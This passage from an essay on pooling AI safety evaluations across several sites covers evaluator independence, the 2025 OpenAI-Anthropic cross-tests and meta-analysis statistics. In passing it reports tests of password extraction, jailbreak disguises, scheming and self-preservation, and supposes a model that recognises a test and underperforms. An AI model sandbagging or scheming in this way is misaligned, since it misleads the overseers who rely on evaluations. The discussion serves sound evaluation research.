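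A centre could also make it harder to publish only convenient results. Suppose a model's true success rate on a test of a dangerous ability is 40%. Ten sites measure it, each with a standard error of five percentage points, and every site that gets more than 40% withholds its result. The published results will average about 36%, and adding more sites that do the same won't correct this.

Trials limit the problem by registering patients before treatment. A centre could likewise number each run before it starts and later ask for the log of every numbered run. But an AI site can repeat a test much more easily than a hospital can repeat a treatment, so it might practise in private and register only runs whose results it expects to like. To prevent this, the centre could keep the test items secret until it issues the number.

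### What could go wrong

A coordinating centre can introduce an error into every site's results, for instance by rescoring all the transcripts with one faulty parser. The best precaution is to have a second team analyse the same records independently. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, similarly warns that government institutes that share too much and avoid all duplication might create a research "monoculture" in which they all rely on the same untested methods.

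Another problem is that whoever holds the data can withhold them. The Cancer Letter recounts a cautionary example from the American breast cancer trials run by Bernard Fisher's group in Pittsburgh. In 1990, staff at the central office found two copies of one patient's report from a Montreal hospital, identical except for the date of surgery. In January 1991, visiting auditors discovered that the surgeon kept files labelled "true" and "false" in French. Fisher told federal officials within weeks, but the story did not reach a front page until March 1994, partly because he had not published a new analysis without the false data.

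The surgeon had been altering records since 1977, mostly to get patients into studies for which they had missed the deadline. The central office had always audited eight charts at every hospital, regardless of size. Investigators eventually found falsifications affecting 99 patients in 1,054 cases. At that rate, eight random charts have only about a 55% chance of including an affected patient, compared with 99% for fifty charts, and an auditor would still have to recognise the falsification.

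Removing the surgeon's patients did not change the main medical conclusions. But Fisher lost his job, and the research organisation, which had about 5,000 doctors and nearly 34,000 participants, had to halt its work. A failure at the coordinating centre can stop work at every site that depends on it.

The centre's database would also be an attractive target. Thurnherr warns that sharing with more parties makes a leak more likely, and that the methods evaluators use to bring out dangerous abilities could help people misuse models. This is a stronger objection to sharing everything with everyone than to having a centre. Suppose there are ten institutes, each keeping its own data, with a 1% chance of a leak at each one every year. If an equally secure centre also held a copy, the chance of any one institute's data leaking would rise from 1% to about 2%. If all ten institutes held everything,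 it would rise to nearly 10%. However, a single leak at the centre would expose the data of all ten.

Governments have further reasons to hold back. When the Network first met, its members promised to share results from domestic evaluations only "as appropriate". Thurnherr sorts what the British and American institutes know into three groups:

- Evaluation standards, software and lessons about running an institute, which they should share by default.
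- Detailed methods and the results for released models, which they should consider case by case.
- Results from before a model's release, unreleased models and companies' secrets, which they should not share with the Network by default, though they might share them with a trusted ally.

The Network's guidance belongs to the first group. A coordinating centre would need material from the second group, and also from the third if its results were to arrive in time to influence a release. Sharing that material would take far more trust than writing a joint guide. Two governments that trust each other could start on their own, but if their results differed, they would need more sites to tell which was wrong.

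Finally, a centre that evaluators set up by agreement would have no legal right of its own to a developer's data. Thurnherr notes that companies may withhold information from an institute if the law does not require them to provide it, especially if they fear that the institute will share it. By September 2026 key companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), but a company that gives an auditor access has not necessarily agreed to let the auditor share its logs with others.

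### Possible hosts

| Host | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Can protect hazardous data and knows how to run tests | Other governments may not trust it with theirs, and it is often a site too |
| Industry body | Developers may be readier to share logs with it | Its members would be analysing tests of their own models |
| Non-profit or university | Belongs to neither a developer nor a government | Needs steady funding, secure facilities and permission to receive data |
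| International body | No single country controls it | Every member has to agree on what it will send |

An industry body is the weakest candidate to run the centre, since developers would have a stake in almost every result. Developers could still help pay for it. Drug companies that pay for trials agree not to see the interim comparisons, and developers could accept a similar rule.

An international body would have the widest legitimacy. The Network is the natural choice, but its members would first have to agree on what to share. It could also have a different member do the analysis in each exercise. This would spread the power that Adan and colleagues found concentrated among the leaders, but each new team would have to learn the work.

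For tests without hazardous content, a university or non-profit institute seems the best choice. Medicine has long relied on such organisations, and they gain experience with each trial. RTI, for example, is the data centre for the cleft trial and one of the three centres in the newborn trial. The AI Evaluator Forum has already published minimum conditions for independent evaluations (AEF-1). Adan and colleagues object that the organisations writing such standards mostly have the necessary infrastructure already, so a centre based on them would have to make room for others.

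A government institute probably needs to handle hazardous tests. It could keep the transcripts in its own secure facility and send the main centre only a code for each item and the number of successes. The main centre could then combine the results and look for faulty sites without holding instructions for a weapon. It could not rescore the transcripts itself, but it could send its scoring program for the institute to run.

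Whoever hosts the centre, the sites should sign an agreement before the first run, as hospitals do. The agreement should let each site keep its own logs and give the centre the right to inspect them. Because of what happened in Pittsburgh, it should also set a date after which any site may publish the joint results if the centre has not.

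## Independence from developers and between sites

A coordinating centre can only analyse what the sites send it, so if a developer has influenced the results, or all the sites have made the same mistake, even a careful analysis will give the wrong answer. Evaluators are supposed to be "independent" to prevent this, but the word has at least three meanings here, and an evaluator can be independent in one sense but not in another.

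### Three meanings of independence

An evaluator is independent of the developer whose model it tests if the developer does not own or govern it, choose its methods or control its conclusions. Sites are independent of one another if an error at one does not make the same error more likely at the others. This is the meaning that matters in the formula for correlated errors. An evaluator is independent of its suppliers if it could keep operating after losing the access or money that any one of them provides.

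Before OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, the American and British institutes evaluated it with what CAISI calls "separate but complementary tests". OpenAI controlled neither institute, and the tests differed. But both institutes could test the unreleased model only because OpenAI gave them access for a limited period.

METR says that it lives on donations, but that AI companies give it access and tokens. In September 2026, it published an assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, made before the model's release (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, but it relied mostly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved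 the final text. The agreement with Anthropic was unpaid, but if a faulty parser at Anthropic had lowered some of the 212 scores, the error would have carried over into METR's assessment.

The table adds two imaginary cases.

| Evaluation | Free of the tested company's control | Methods differ from other sites' | Own money and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and British institutes test o1 | Yes | Yes | Money only |
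| METR assesses Mythos 5.1 | Mostly, but Anthropic could edit the text | Partly, since much of the data came from Anthropic | Money only |
| Five universities test an openly available model with one benchmark and one judge model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two teams at one developer write separate tests of its model | No | Yes | No |

Most people would call the five universities independent, yet their average could be badly wrong. The two teams at the developer would be better than the universities at catching each other's bugs, but both might hesitate to report a result that delays a release.

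### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Both published their results that August. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes the assessments as simultaneous. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models can also reason before they answer, and OpenAI left this switched on for most tests.

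| OpenAI's test | What the model faced | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a secret | Users trying to extract a password or phrase from its instructions | Both Claude models and o3 protected every password; on phrases, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini |
| Conflicting instructions | Users pressing it over several turns to break a rule set earlier | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
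| StrongREJECT | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse |
| Maths tutor | Students trying to get the answer instead of help | o3 and o4-mini did very well; Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning |
| Hallucination | Difficult factual questions without tools such as web browsing | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more false statements |
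| Scheming | Situations in which a model might deceive people | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic tested for misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), mostly through long simulated conversations about difficult or high-stakes situations. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

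Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model, such as filters, because these would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore apply to the models rather than the products that customers used. They were also slightly out of date when published, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier in August.

The companies exchanged tests without the common protocol of a trial. They did not agree on a set of items, a scoring rule or a plan of analysis. OpenAI used its existing tests with minimal changes and said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models much better. The format of the instructions also differed between the companies' models, so OpenAI left out some tests that would have been unfair.

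Anthropic's models came first in OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions, and an OpenAI model did best in Anthropic's tests, so the published results don't fit well with the suspicion that each company's tests favour its own models. OpenAI had a good explanation for the first result. Its testers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed the same prompts to Claude. Attacks that worked on one company's models will make those models look worse than others, which may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

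Scoring also affected the comparison. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the StrongREJECT failures and concluded that mistakes by the automated grader caused most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away tenants with children or disabilities without admitting it. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 advised applying the same legitimate criteria to everyone, and the grader marked this harmless answer as a failure. OpenAI published the correction even though it favoured a competitor, but readers had to rely on OpenAI to look for such errors.

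### What a third site would have added

Because each company ran only its own tests, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two sets of results came from the tests and how much from the company running them. A third site could have separated the two by running both sets on all six models. Suppose OpenAI's tests put an OpenAI model six points ahead of an Anthropic model, while Anthropic's tests put it two points behind. These invented figures have at least two possible explanations, which predict different results at the third site:

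| OpenAI model's lead, in points | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| When each company runs its own tests | +6 | −2 |
| At a third site, if each company gave its own model a four-point advantage | +2 | +2 |
| At a third site, if the tests measure different abilities | +6 | −2 |

If each company had favoured its own model, for instance by choosing settings that suited it, the advantage would disappear at a third site that treated both models alike. If the tests measured different things, the disagreement would remain and an average would be misleading. The third site would also need its own way of scoring the answers, because using OpenAI's grader would repeat the same mistakes about Opus 4 and appear to confirm the wrong result.

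The exchange did show the value of another organisation's ideas. Anthropic said that "no single research team" could explore every useful way to design such scenarios, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. OpenAI found Anthropic's more unusual scenarios valuable, including some about whistleblowing. It also thought that standardisation would make future exchanges easier, and that CAISI, AISI and similar bodies could contribute to that work.

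Competitors are not ideal judges of each other, however. Each had a motive to find faults in the other's models, but each also needed the other to relax its safeguards, and a harsh report might have ended the cooperation. Neither would have benefited if the public came to think all such models were dangerous.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a standard for the relationship between an outside evaluator and a developer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies the main conditions to its own tests of biological risk.

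| Condition | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for a version close to the one the developer will release, and for one without safety filters or safety training; states publicly if its access was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts money that depends on the results; discloses funding and other conflicts |
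| Freedom of analysis | Chooses its own methods and controls the interpretation and wording of its public reports |
| Disclosure | Publishes the tests, settings, results, model configurations and period of access |
| Sensitive information | Lets developers point out trade secrets for removal, but not hide unfavourable findings; says whether the removals affect its conclusions |

These conditions all concern an evaluator's dealings with a developer. Ten evaluators could meet them all and still use the same questions and the same judge model. SecureBio takes further precautions with its own tests, such as keeping a private set of tasks, but that protects against leaks rather than errors it shares with other sites.

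The Forum came closer to a multi-site design in a letter of September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks each company to take in several evaluation organisations and let them report how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff. It also asks that evaluators have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work. Companies could remove information only temporarily and for a few reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.

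### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) questioned whether the Forum's members are independent. Bak-Coleman argued that many of them belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism and in which the same people keep appearing. For example, a METR board member used to advise Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another Forum member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

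For pooling, shared donors matter mainly because they may influence which risks organisations study. A danger that few of the donors worry about could then go untested at every site. A shared donor will not make two organisations' parsers fail on the same question.

People involved in the project responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In his second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (3 December 2026), he complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages and hardly engages with existing research on conflicts of interest. His more serious objections are about particular gaps.

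AEF-1's checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman reports that one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, and that the answer to the checklist question was still no. He cites METR's own disclosures page, so METR did not hide the talks. AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, which ought to cover a job offer. But a checklist is meant for things people forget or prefer not to mention, and a question about the last four years would be easy to add.

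AEF-1 says that the developer of the tested system must not control the evaluator, but does not expressly apply this rule to the developer's rivals. Goodfire, one of the organisations OpenAI chose as embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public evidence shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He prefers the rule of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

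The hardest problem for any standard is future access. An evaluator who wants to test a developer's next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one, and disclosing that interest doesn't remove it. The problem would remain even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose ten evaluators measure how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task, and lasting differences in method make their results vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the developer invites back only the five with the lowest results, their average result next time will be about 3.7 points lower, in expectation, than the average for all ten would have been.

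In its earlier letter, the Forum partly answers two of these objections. It says that no frontier AI company, including a developer's rivals, should own or govern an embedded evaluator. It also calls for companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, and for evaluators to have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. But the letter sets no waiting period for former employees, and a company could decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason.

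A safer solution is for someone other than the developers to choose the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. It claims that safety claims rely entirely on companies and the vendors they select, which describes private evaluation fairly well but overlooks government institutes. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. This would weaken the link between the company that pays and the company tested, but developers as a group could still favour lenient evaluators unless people outside the industry decided how to spend the money.

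### Auditors under the White House Accord

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

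These reported terms do not require the auditors to use shared methods or send their results to one place. Six companies could hire six auditors, each using a different method and reporting only to its client. The companies will also have hired their auditors before the minimum standards exist. Those standards could still help, but rules about internal controls are different from a protocol for testing models. An auditor might confirm that a company followed its own testing procedure without finding out whether another site would get the same score.

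Avani Desai, in *Schellman CEO* (2026), sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and might gain from stricter rules on who may do them, though that does not invalidate the question. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns more generally, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

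### Access and evidence

More access does not automatically give the public better evidence, as Brookings says in the title of its article on evaluation. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic shared extensive private data but had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

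Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence they cannot see. It also said that much of this hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another site would be most useful here, because a second evaluator with the same access might have interpreted the evidence differently. Anthropic's reason for secrecy would not rule out giving a second evaluator that access, provided it was not another developer.

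An evaluator that depends on a company for access can still disagree with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence that METR was free to reach its own conclusions, although outsiders can't see what a less dependent evaluator would have written.

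### What companies do with the findings

A trustworthy finding achieves little if nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

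For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed the fault without saying so would count as not having responded, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often companies ignore warnings. Outsiders can confirm a suitable response in only 25 cases. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these involved binding action.

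The study does not compare findings from one site with findings that several sites confirmed. A developer would probably find a joint result harder to dismiss, especially if the sites had used different methods, but it should still have a duty to reply. Its agreement with the sites could require a written response within, say, 30 days, and a repeat of the relevant tests once the developer says it has fixed the problem.

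### Whether a developer can be a site

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessment as an addition to what developers do. It says third parties can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supplement its expertise. In a multicentre evaluation, the developer would instead be one site among several, with the same duties as the rest.

Drug trials are only a partial precedent. A manufacturer may sponsor a trial of its own drug, but it does not usually run any of the trial's hospitals, and regulators can inspect the trial. A developer that tests its own model both runs the tests and judges the results.

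There are still good reasons to include developers. They know their models best, can test versions without safeguards, can usually do far more runs than an outside group and may be better at elicitation. An evaluation without the developer would also lose data such as the 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic gave METR.

Developers' results are more credible when they go against the developers' interests. If a developer finds that its model can help to make a biological weapon, it has little reason to exaggerate, because the finding could delay the release. A finding that the model cannot help suits the developer, so it needs checking. The incentive is less clear in cybersecurity, where a high score can both alarm regulators and attract customers.

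A developer could reasonably serve as a site on five conditions:

1. *At least two outside sites test the same version on the same items.* With only one, nobody could tell which of the two was wrong if their results differed.
2. *The developer never receives all the items.* Since it could train on any it receives, the outside sites should keep a separate set and, where possible, run it on machines that the developer does not control.
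3. *Someone else checks the scoring.* The developer sends every transcript to the coordinating centre, where people who don't know which site produced it rescore a random sample. If the developer had wrongly marked 5% of attempts as failures, a sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.
4. *The report gives the overall result with and without the developer.* If three outside sites find success rates of 50%, 51% and 52% and the developer finds 39%, the average is 48% with the developer and 51% without it.
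5. *The developer cannot block publication.* It may ask for the removal of trade secrets and dangerous details within a fixed period, but the other sites decide what to say about the results and whether the removals affect them.

The same conditions should apply to a rival developer, which may have opposite interests. These conditions cannot stop a developer from practising in private, so the centre has another reason to withhold the items until it has registered the run. If no outside site can run the same items on the same version, the developer's figure should appear separately as the company's own claim and be excluded from any joint estimate.

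## Pooling results into one estimate

Once a coordinating centre has decided whose results to include, it has to combine them. In a multicentre trial, researchers average the benefit found at each hospital, not the hospitals' death rates. Averaging the scores that sites gave an AI model, though the obvious method, is like averaging death rates, and most AI evaluations measure nothing comparable to a treatment's benefit.

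### What a trial averages

Each hospital has both treated and untreated patients, so its general level of outcomes cancels out when analysts subtract one group's results from the other's. Meta-analyses of separate trials work in the same way. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers first calculate the treatment's effect within each study, then take a weighted average of the effects.

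Adding up all the patients as if they came from one trial can reverse the direction of the effect, as in the invented example of two hospitals at the start. In *Simpson's paradox visualized*, Rücker and Schumacher (2008) found this reversal in a real meta-analysis of heart attacks among people taking rosiglitazone. They found the same kind of reversal in nine of 157 other meta-analyses, though none of the nine was statistically significant. Such reversals tend to occur when some trials have treatment groups of very different sizes.

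Evaluators have no untreated group's result to subtract from an ordinary AI score, so the score still includes any effects of the site's prompts, tools and scoring. An average of scores from several sites includes the average of those effects.

### Adding a reference model

Sites can create a comparison by also testing a reference model, a known, fixed model that is the same at every site. Suppose site A scores the new model at 82 and the reference at 70, while site B scores them at 74 and 62. The new model's scores differ by eight points between sites, but both sites find it 12 points better than the reference. If each score is the model's level plus a site effect, subtracting the reference score cancels the site effect.

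Here are the same two sites with three more:

| Site | New model (%) | Reference model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 70 | 12 |
| B | 74 | 62 | 12 |
| C | 79 | 64 | 15 |
| D | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| E | 85 | 73 | 12 |
| Average | 78 | 66 | 12 |

The new model's scores range over 15 points and the differences over only six.

Including the reference doubles the number of attempts and adds its own chance error, but it is usually worthwhile. Under the earlier assumptions of 100 shared items, five runs of each, a run standard deviation of 30 points and a site standard deviation of 3, and ignoring error from the choice of items, a site's score for one model is typically off by 3.3 points, while its estimate of the difference between two models is typically off by 1.9.

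An openly available model makes the best reference because every site can keep its own copy, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts.

### When the site effect does not cancel

The subtraction works only if a site's methods help or hurt both models equally. Comparisons of scaffolds offer some evidence on whether they do, since sites choose their own scaffolds.

The most encouraging result comes from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults for agents to repair. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) predicted each published score by adding a fixed amount for the model to one for the scaffold, which explained 98.9% of the variation. However, the analysis estimated 16 numbers from only 20 combinations of seven models and ten scaffolds. Such a fit would explain about 79% of the variation even in pure noise. The usual correction for this lowers 98.9% to about 95%, which is still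 high.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, on 15 retail tasks. Switching from one scaffold to another lowered each model's score by three tasks, so Sonnet stayed one task ahead. Under a third scaffold, its lead grew to three tasks. The larger lead could easily be chance, since Sonnet's score moved by two tasks when the researchers reran it with an unchanged set-up, so it doesn't show that the method fails.

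In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that changing only the scaffold could move one model's score on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, by 28 points. The scaffold's effect also differed significantly between models in every part of the data. Two sites using different scaffolds would then get different results for the new model's lead as well as its score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that on some benchmarks changing the scaffold substantially alters which models look best, and recommends testing the same models with several scaffolds. In a joint evaluation, every site could run both models with the same two or three scaffolds, and the centre could pool the differences between the models separately for each scaffold.

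Judge models pose a similar problem. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same set of calls. About 33% of the variation in scores came from some judges generally giving higher scores than others. Using the same judge to compare two models cancels this variation, but not another 32%, which came mostly from differences between judges that changed from call to call.

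A site effect can also shrink near the top of the scale. If site A made its test easier, so that the reference scored 95%, the new model could no longer lead by 12 points. Comparing odds, the number of successes per failure, avoids this limit. At site A, the new model's odds were originally 1.95 times the reference's. The same ratio on the easier test would give the new model a score of 97.4%, a lead of 2.4 points. Deeks and colleagues report that ratios are on average more consistent across medical trials than differences in percentage points, and they advise against pooling differences without a clear reason. The choice matters less in the middle of the scale, where site B's ratio of 1.74 is not far from site A's.

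A reference model does not remove errors that affect only the new model. If the new model trained on the test items and the older reference did not, the difference will be too large at every site. The difference will be too small if only the new model recognises the test and underperforms.

The difference between two models' scores also doesn't measure how capable either model is. A developer may have promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 80% of the tasks, and evaluators can't tell from a 12-point lead over the reference whether the new model has reached that level. The sites could agree on a standard score for the reference, say 66, and add 12 to it, but any error in the standard score would carry over to the new model's estimated score.

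### Fixed effects and random effects

To combine the sites' results, whether scores or differences, analysts need each result *y* and its standard error *s*. Fixed-effect pooling assumes that all *k* sites are measuring exactly the same quantity and that their results differ only by chance. More precise results get more weight:

*w* = 1/*s*²

pooled estimate = Σ*wy* / Σ*w*

standard error = 1/√Σ*w*

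Analysts can check the assumption with Q, which measures how far the results lie from the pooled estimate, relative to their standard errors:

Q = Σ*w*(*y* − pooled estimate)²

If only chance is at work, Q will be around *k* − 1. I² is the share of the variation that chance does not explain, and τ² (tau-squared) is the variance between the sites' true values. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* gives the most widely used formula for τ²:

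I² = (Q − (*k* − 1)) / Q

τ² = (Q − (*k* − 1)) / (Σ*w* − Σ*w*²/Σ*w*)

Both are set to zero if the formula gives a negative number. The square root, τ, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the scores.

Random-effects pooling assumes that the sites' true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. It uses the same formulas for the estimate and its standard error, but weights each site by 1/(*s*² + τ²). When τ is large, all sites get nearly equal weight, and testing more items at one site hardly improves the estimate.

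Applied to the five sites above, with the standard errors calculated earlier, the formulas show how much the reference model helps:

| | New model's score | Difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Q (about 4 expected by chance) | 81 | 5 |
| I² | 95% | 20% |
| τ, in points | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Random-effects estimate | 78 | 12 |
| 95% interval | 70.5 to 85.5 | 9.4 to 14.6 |

The 95% interval describes uncertainty about the average across sites. To estimate what another site might find, analysts calculate a prediction interval, which also includes the variation between sites. Here, the prediction interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five studies or more, as there are here. They also say that analysts should never choose between fixed and random effects by testing for heterogeneity. The choice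 depends on whether the sites could plausibly be measuring the same thing.

### The British and American SQuAD scores

These formulas can be applied to the 2024 pilot. On the reading test SQuAD 2.0, the British institute scored Llama at 73.3 ± 0.4 and the American institute scored it at 82.7 ± 0.3, with deliberately different prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes did not specify what ± means, but it is probably the standard error. On the pilot's mathematics test, GSM8K, the British institute reported 94.8% ± 0.6, and 0.6 points is the standard error of that score on the test's 1,319 problems.

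On that reading, the British score has a weight of 1/0.4² = 6.25 and the American score a weight of 1/0.3² = 11.1. The results are:

| | Fixed effect | Random effects |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the American score | 64% | 50% |
| Pooled score | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| Standard error | 0.24 | 4.7 |

The fixed-effect estimate looks more precise than either institute's own result, but it describes neither test. Singapore's result of 77.5, from a third prompt, is also outside the estimate's 95% interval of 78.8 to 79.8. Deeks and colleagues warn that in medicine, too, a fixed-effect summary may describe an effect that does not exist in any population. If both institutes used the same questions, their errors were not independent, and even the standard error of 0.24 is too small.

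Q is about 353, whereas chance alone would give about 1. I² is 99.7% and τ is 6.6 points. The random-effects estimate at least allows for this disagreement, but it estimates the average score over all the prompts that institutes like these might write, which nobody had asked for.

I² can be high even when sites disagree only slightly, because it measures their disagreement relative to chance error, which is small in very precise tests. On GSM8K, after the teams had corrected their code, the British score was 94.8 ± 0.6 and the American one 96.4 ± 0.5. The scores differ by only 1.6 points, yet I² is still 76%, which falls in the range that Deeks and colleagues call "considerable" heterogeneity. The two methods give 95.7 and 95.6, so the choice between them hardly matters. The sites should therefore always report τ too, which is about one point here.

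### Why two or three sites are too few

With only two sites, τ, the true standard deviation between sites, must be estimated from a single difference. The 9.4-point difference on SQuAD is compatible with a τ anywhere from about 3 points to more than 200, even though the maximum score is 100.

Analysts can allow for this uncertainty with the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman (HKSJ) method. For two sites, it multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96, so the 95% interval for the pooled SQuAD score runs from 18 to 138. The ordinary method gives a more plausible 69 to 87, but it treats the estimated τ of 6.6 as if it were the known value. Deeks and colleagues find neither method satisfactory with two or three studies and advise reporting the results of both.

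Adding a third site, Singapore, gives an average SQuAD score of 77.8 and an HKSJ interval of about 66 to 90, which is still wide but far more reasonable than the interval from two sites. Singapore gave no standard error for its score, but any plausible value would be tiny compared with the gaps between the institutes' scores.

The formula can also make the opposite mistake and estimate no variation between sites that truly differ. This is harder to notice because agreement looks like good news. Suppose the true standard deviation between sites, τ, is 3 points and each result has a chance error of 1.3. With two sites, there is still about a 32% chance that the results will be close enough for the formula to estimate τ as exactly zero. With three sites, the chance is about 15%. In *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015) describe three studies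 of a genetic variant and childhood arthritis. The estimate of τ was zero, but the data were also compatible with an I² of 90%. Whether the variant appeared to be linked to the disease depended on the method used to calculate the interval.

*A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data* reports that more than half of the medical meta-analyses in Cochrane's database include only two or three studies. It suggests assuming a moderate or large τ and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Röver and colleagues suggest using outside evidence about the likely size of τ. AI institutes could collect such evidence by publishing every site's results from each joint exercise, even for models no longer in use. After ten exercises with three sites each, they would have a much better idea of how much competent sites usually differ.

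### The cybersecurity exercise

The Network used a more elaborate method in its 2025 exercise on agents. In the cybersecurity part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office tested two openly available models, E and F, on two sets of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of characters. Cybench has 40 tasks at a professional level, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier.

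The sites first ran a shared baseline, with ten attempts at each task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running commands and Python programs. Each site then varied different settings, such as the temperature, token limit, prompt or tools.

A hierarchical Bayesian model combined all the runs. It estimates effects at several levels at once, here for tasks, the benchmarks they belong to, and the AI models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the software, which the British institute developed. The method relies mainly on partial pooling, a compromise between treating every group separately and treating them all as one. Suppose a group of tasks has a success rate of 40% with a standard error of 6 points, while other groups average 60% with a standard deviation of 6 points. Partial pooling moves the group's estimate to 50%. If the group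 had enough data for a standard error of 3 points, its estimate would move only to 44%.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignore these levels produce biased estimates and can create spurious differences between models. Partial pooling is well supported across many tasks, but pooling across two AI models has the same difficulty as pooling the two SQuAD scores, so the result depends more on the analysts' starting assumptions.

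Seah and colleagues report these main findings:

- The choice of benchmark mattered most, since both models did far worse on Cybench.
- Model E tended to do better than Model F, though their intervals overlapped slightly.
- Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. The agents often found a way round a missing tool, for instance by running commands from inside a Python program.
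- Doubling the token limit to 5 million brought almost no extra successes. Model E reached the 2.5 million limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but mostly because it was going in circles.
- Higher temperatures made one of the models worse.

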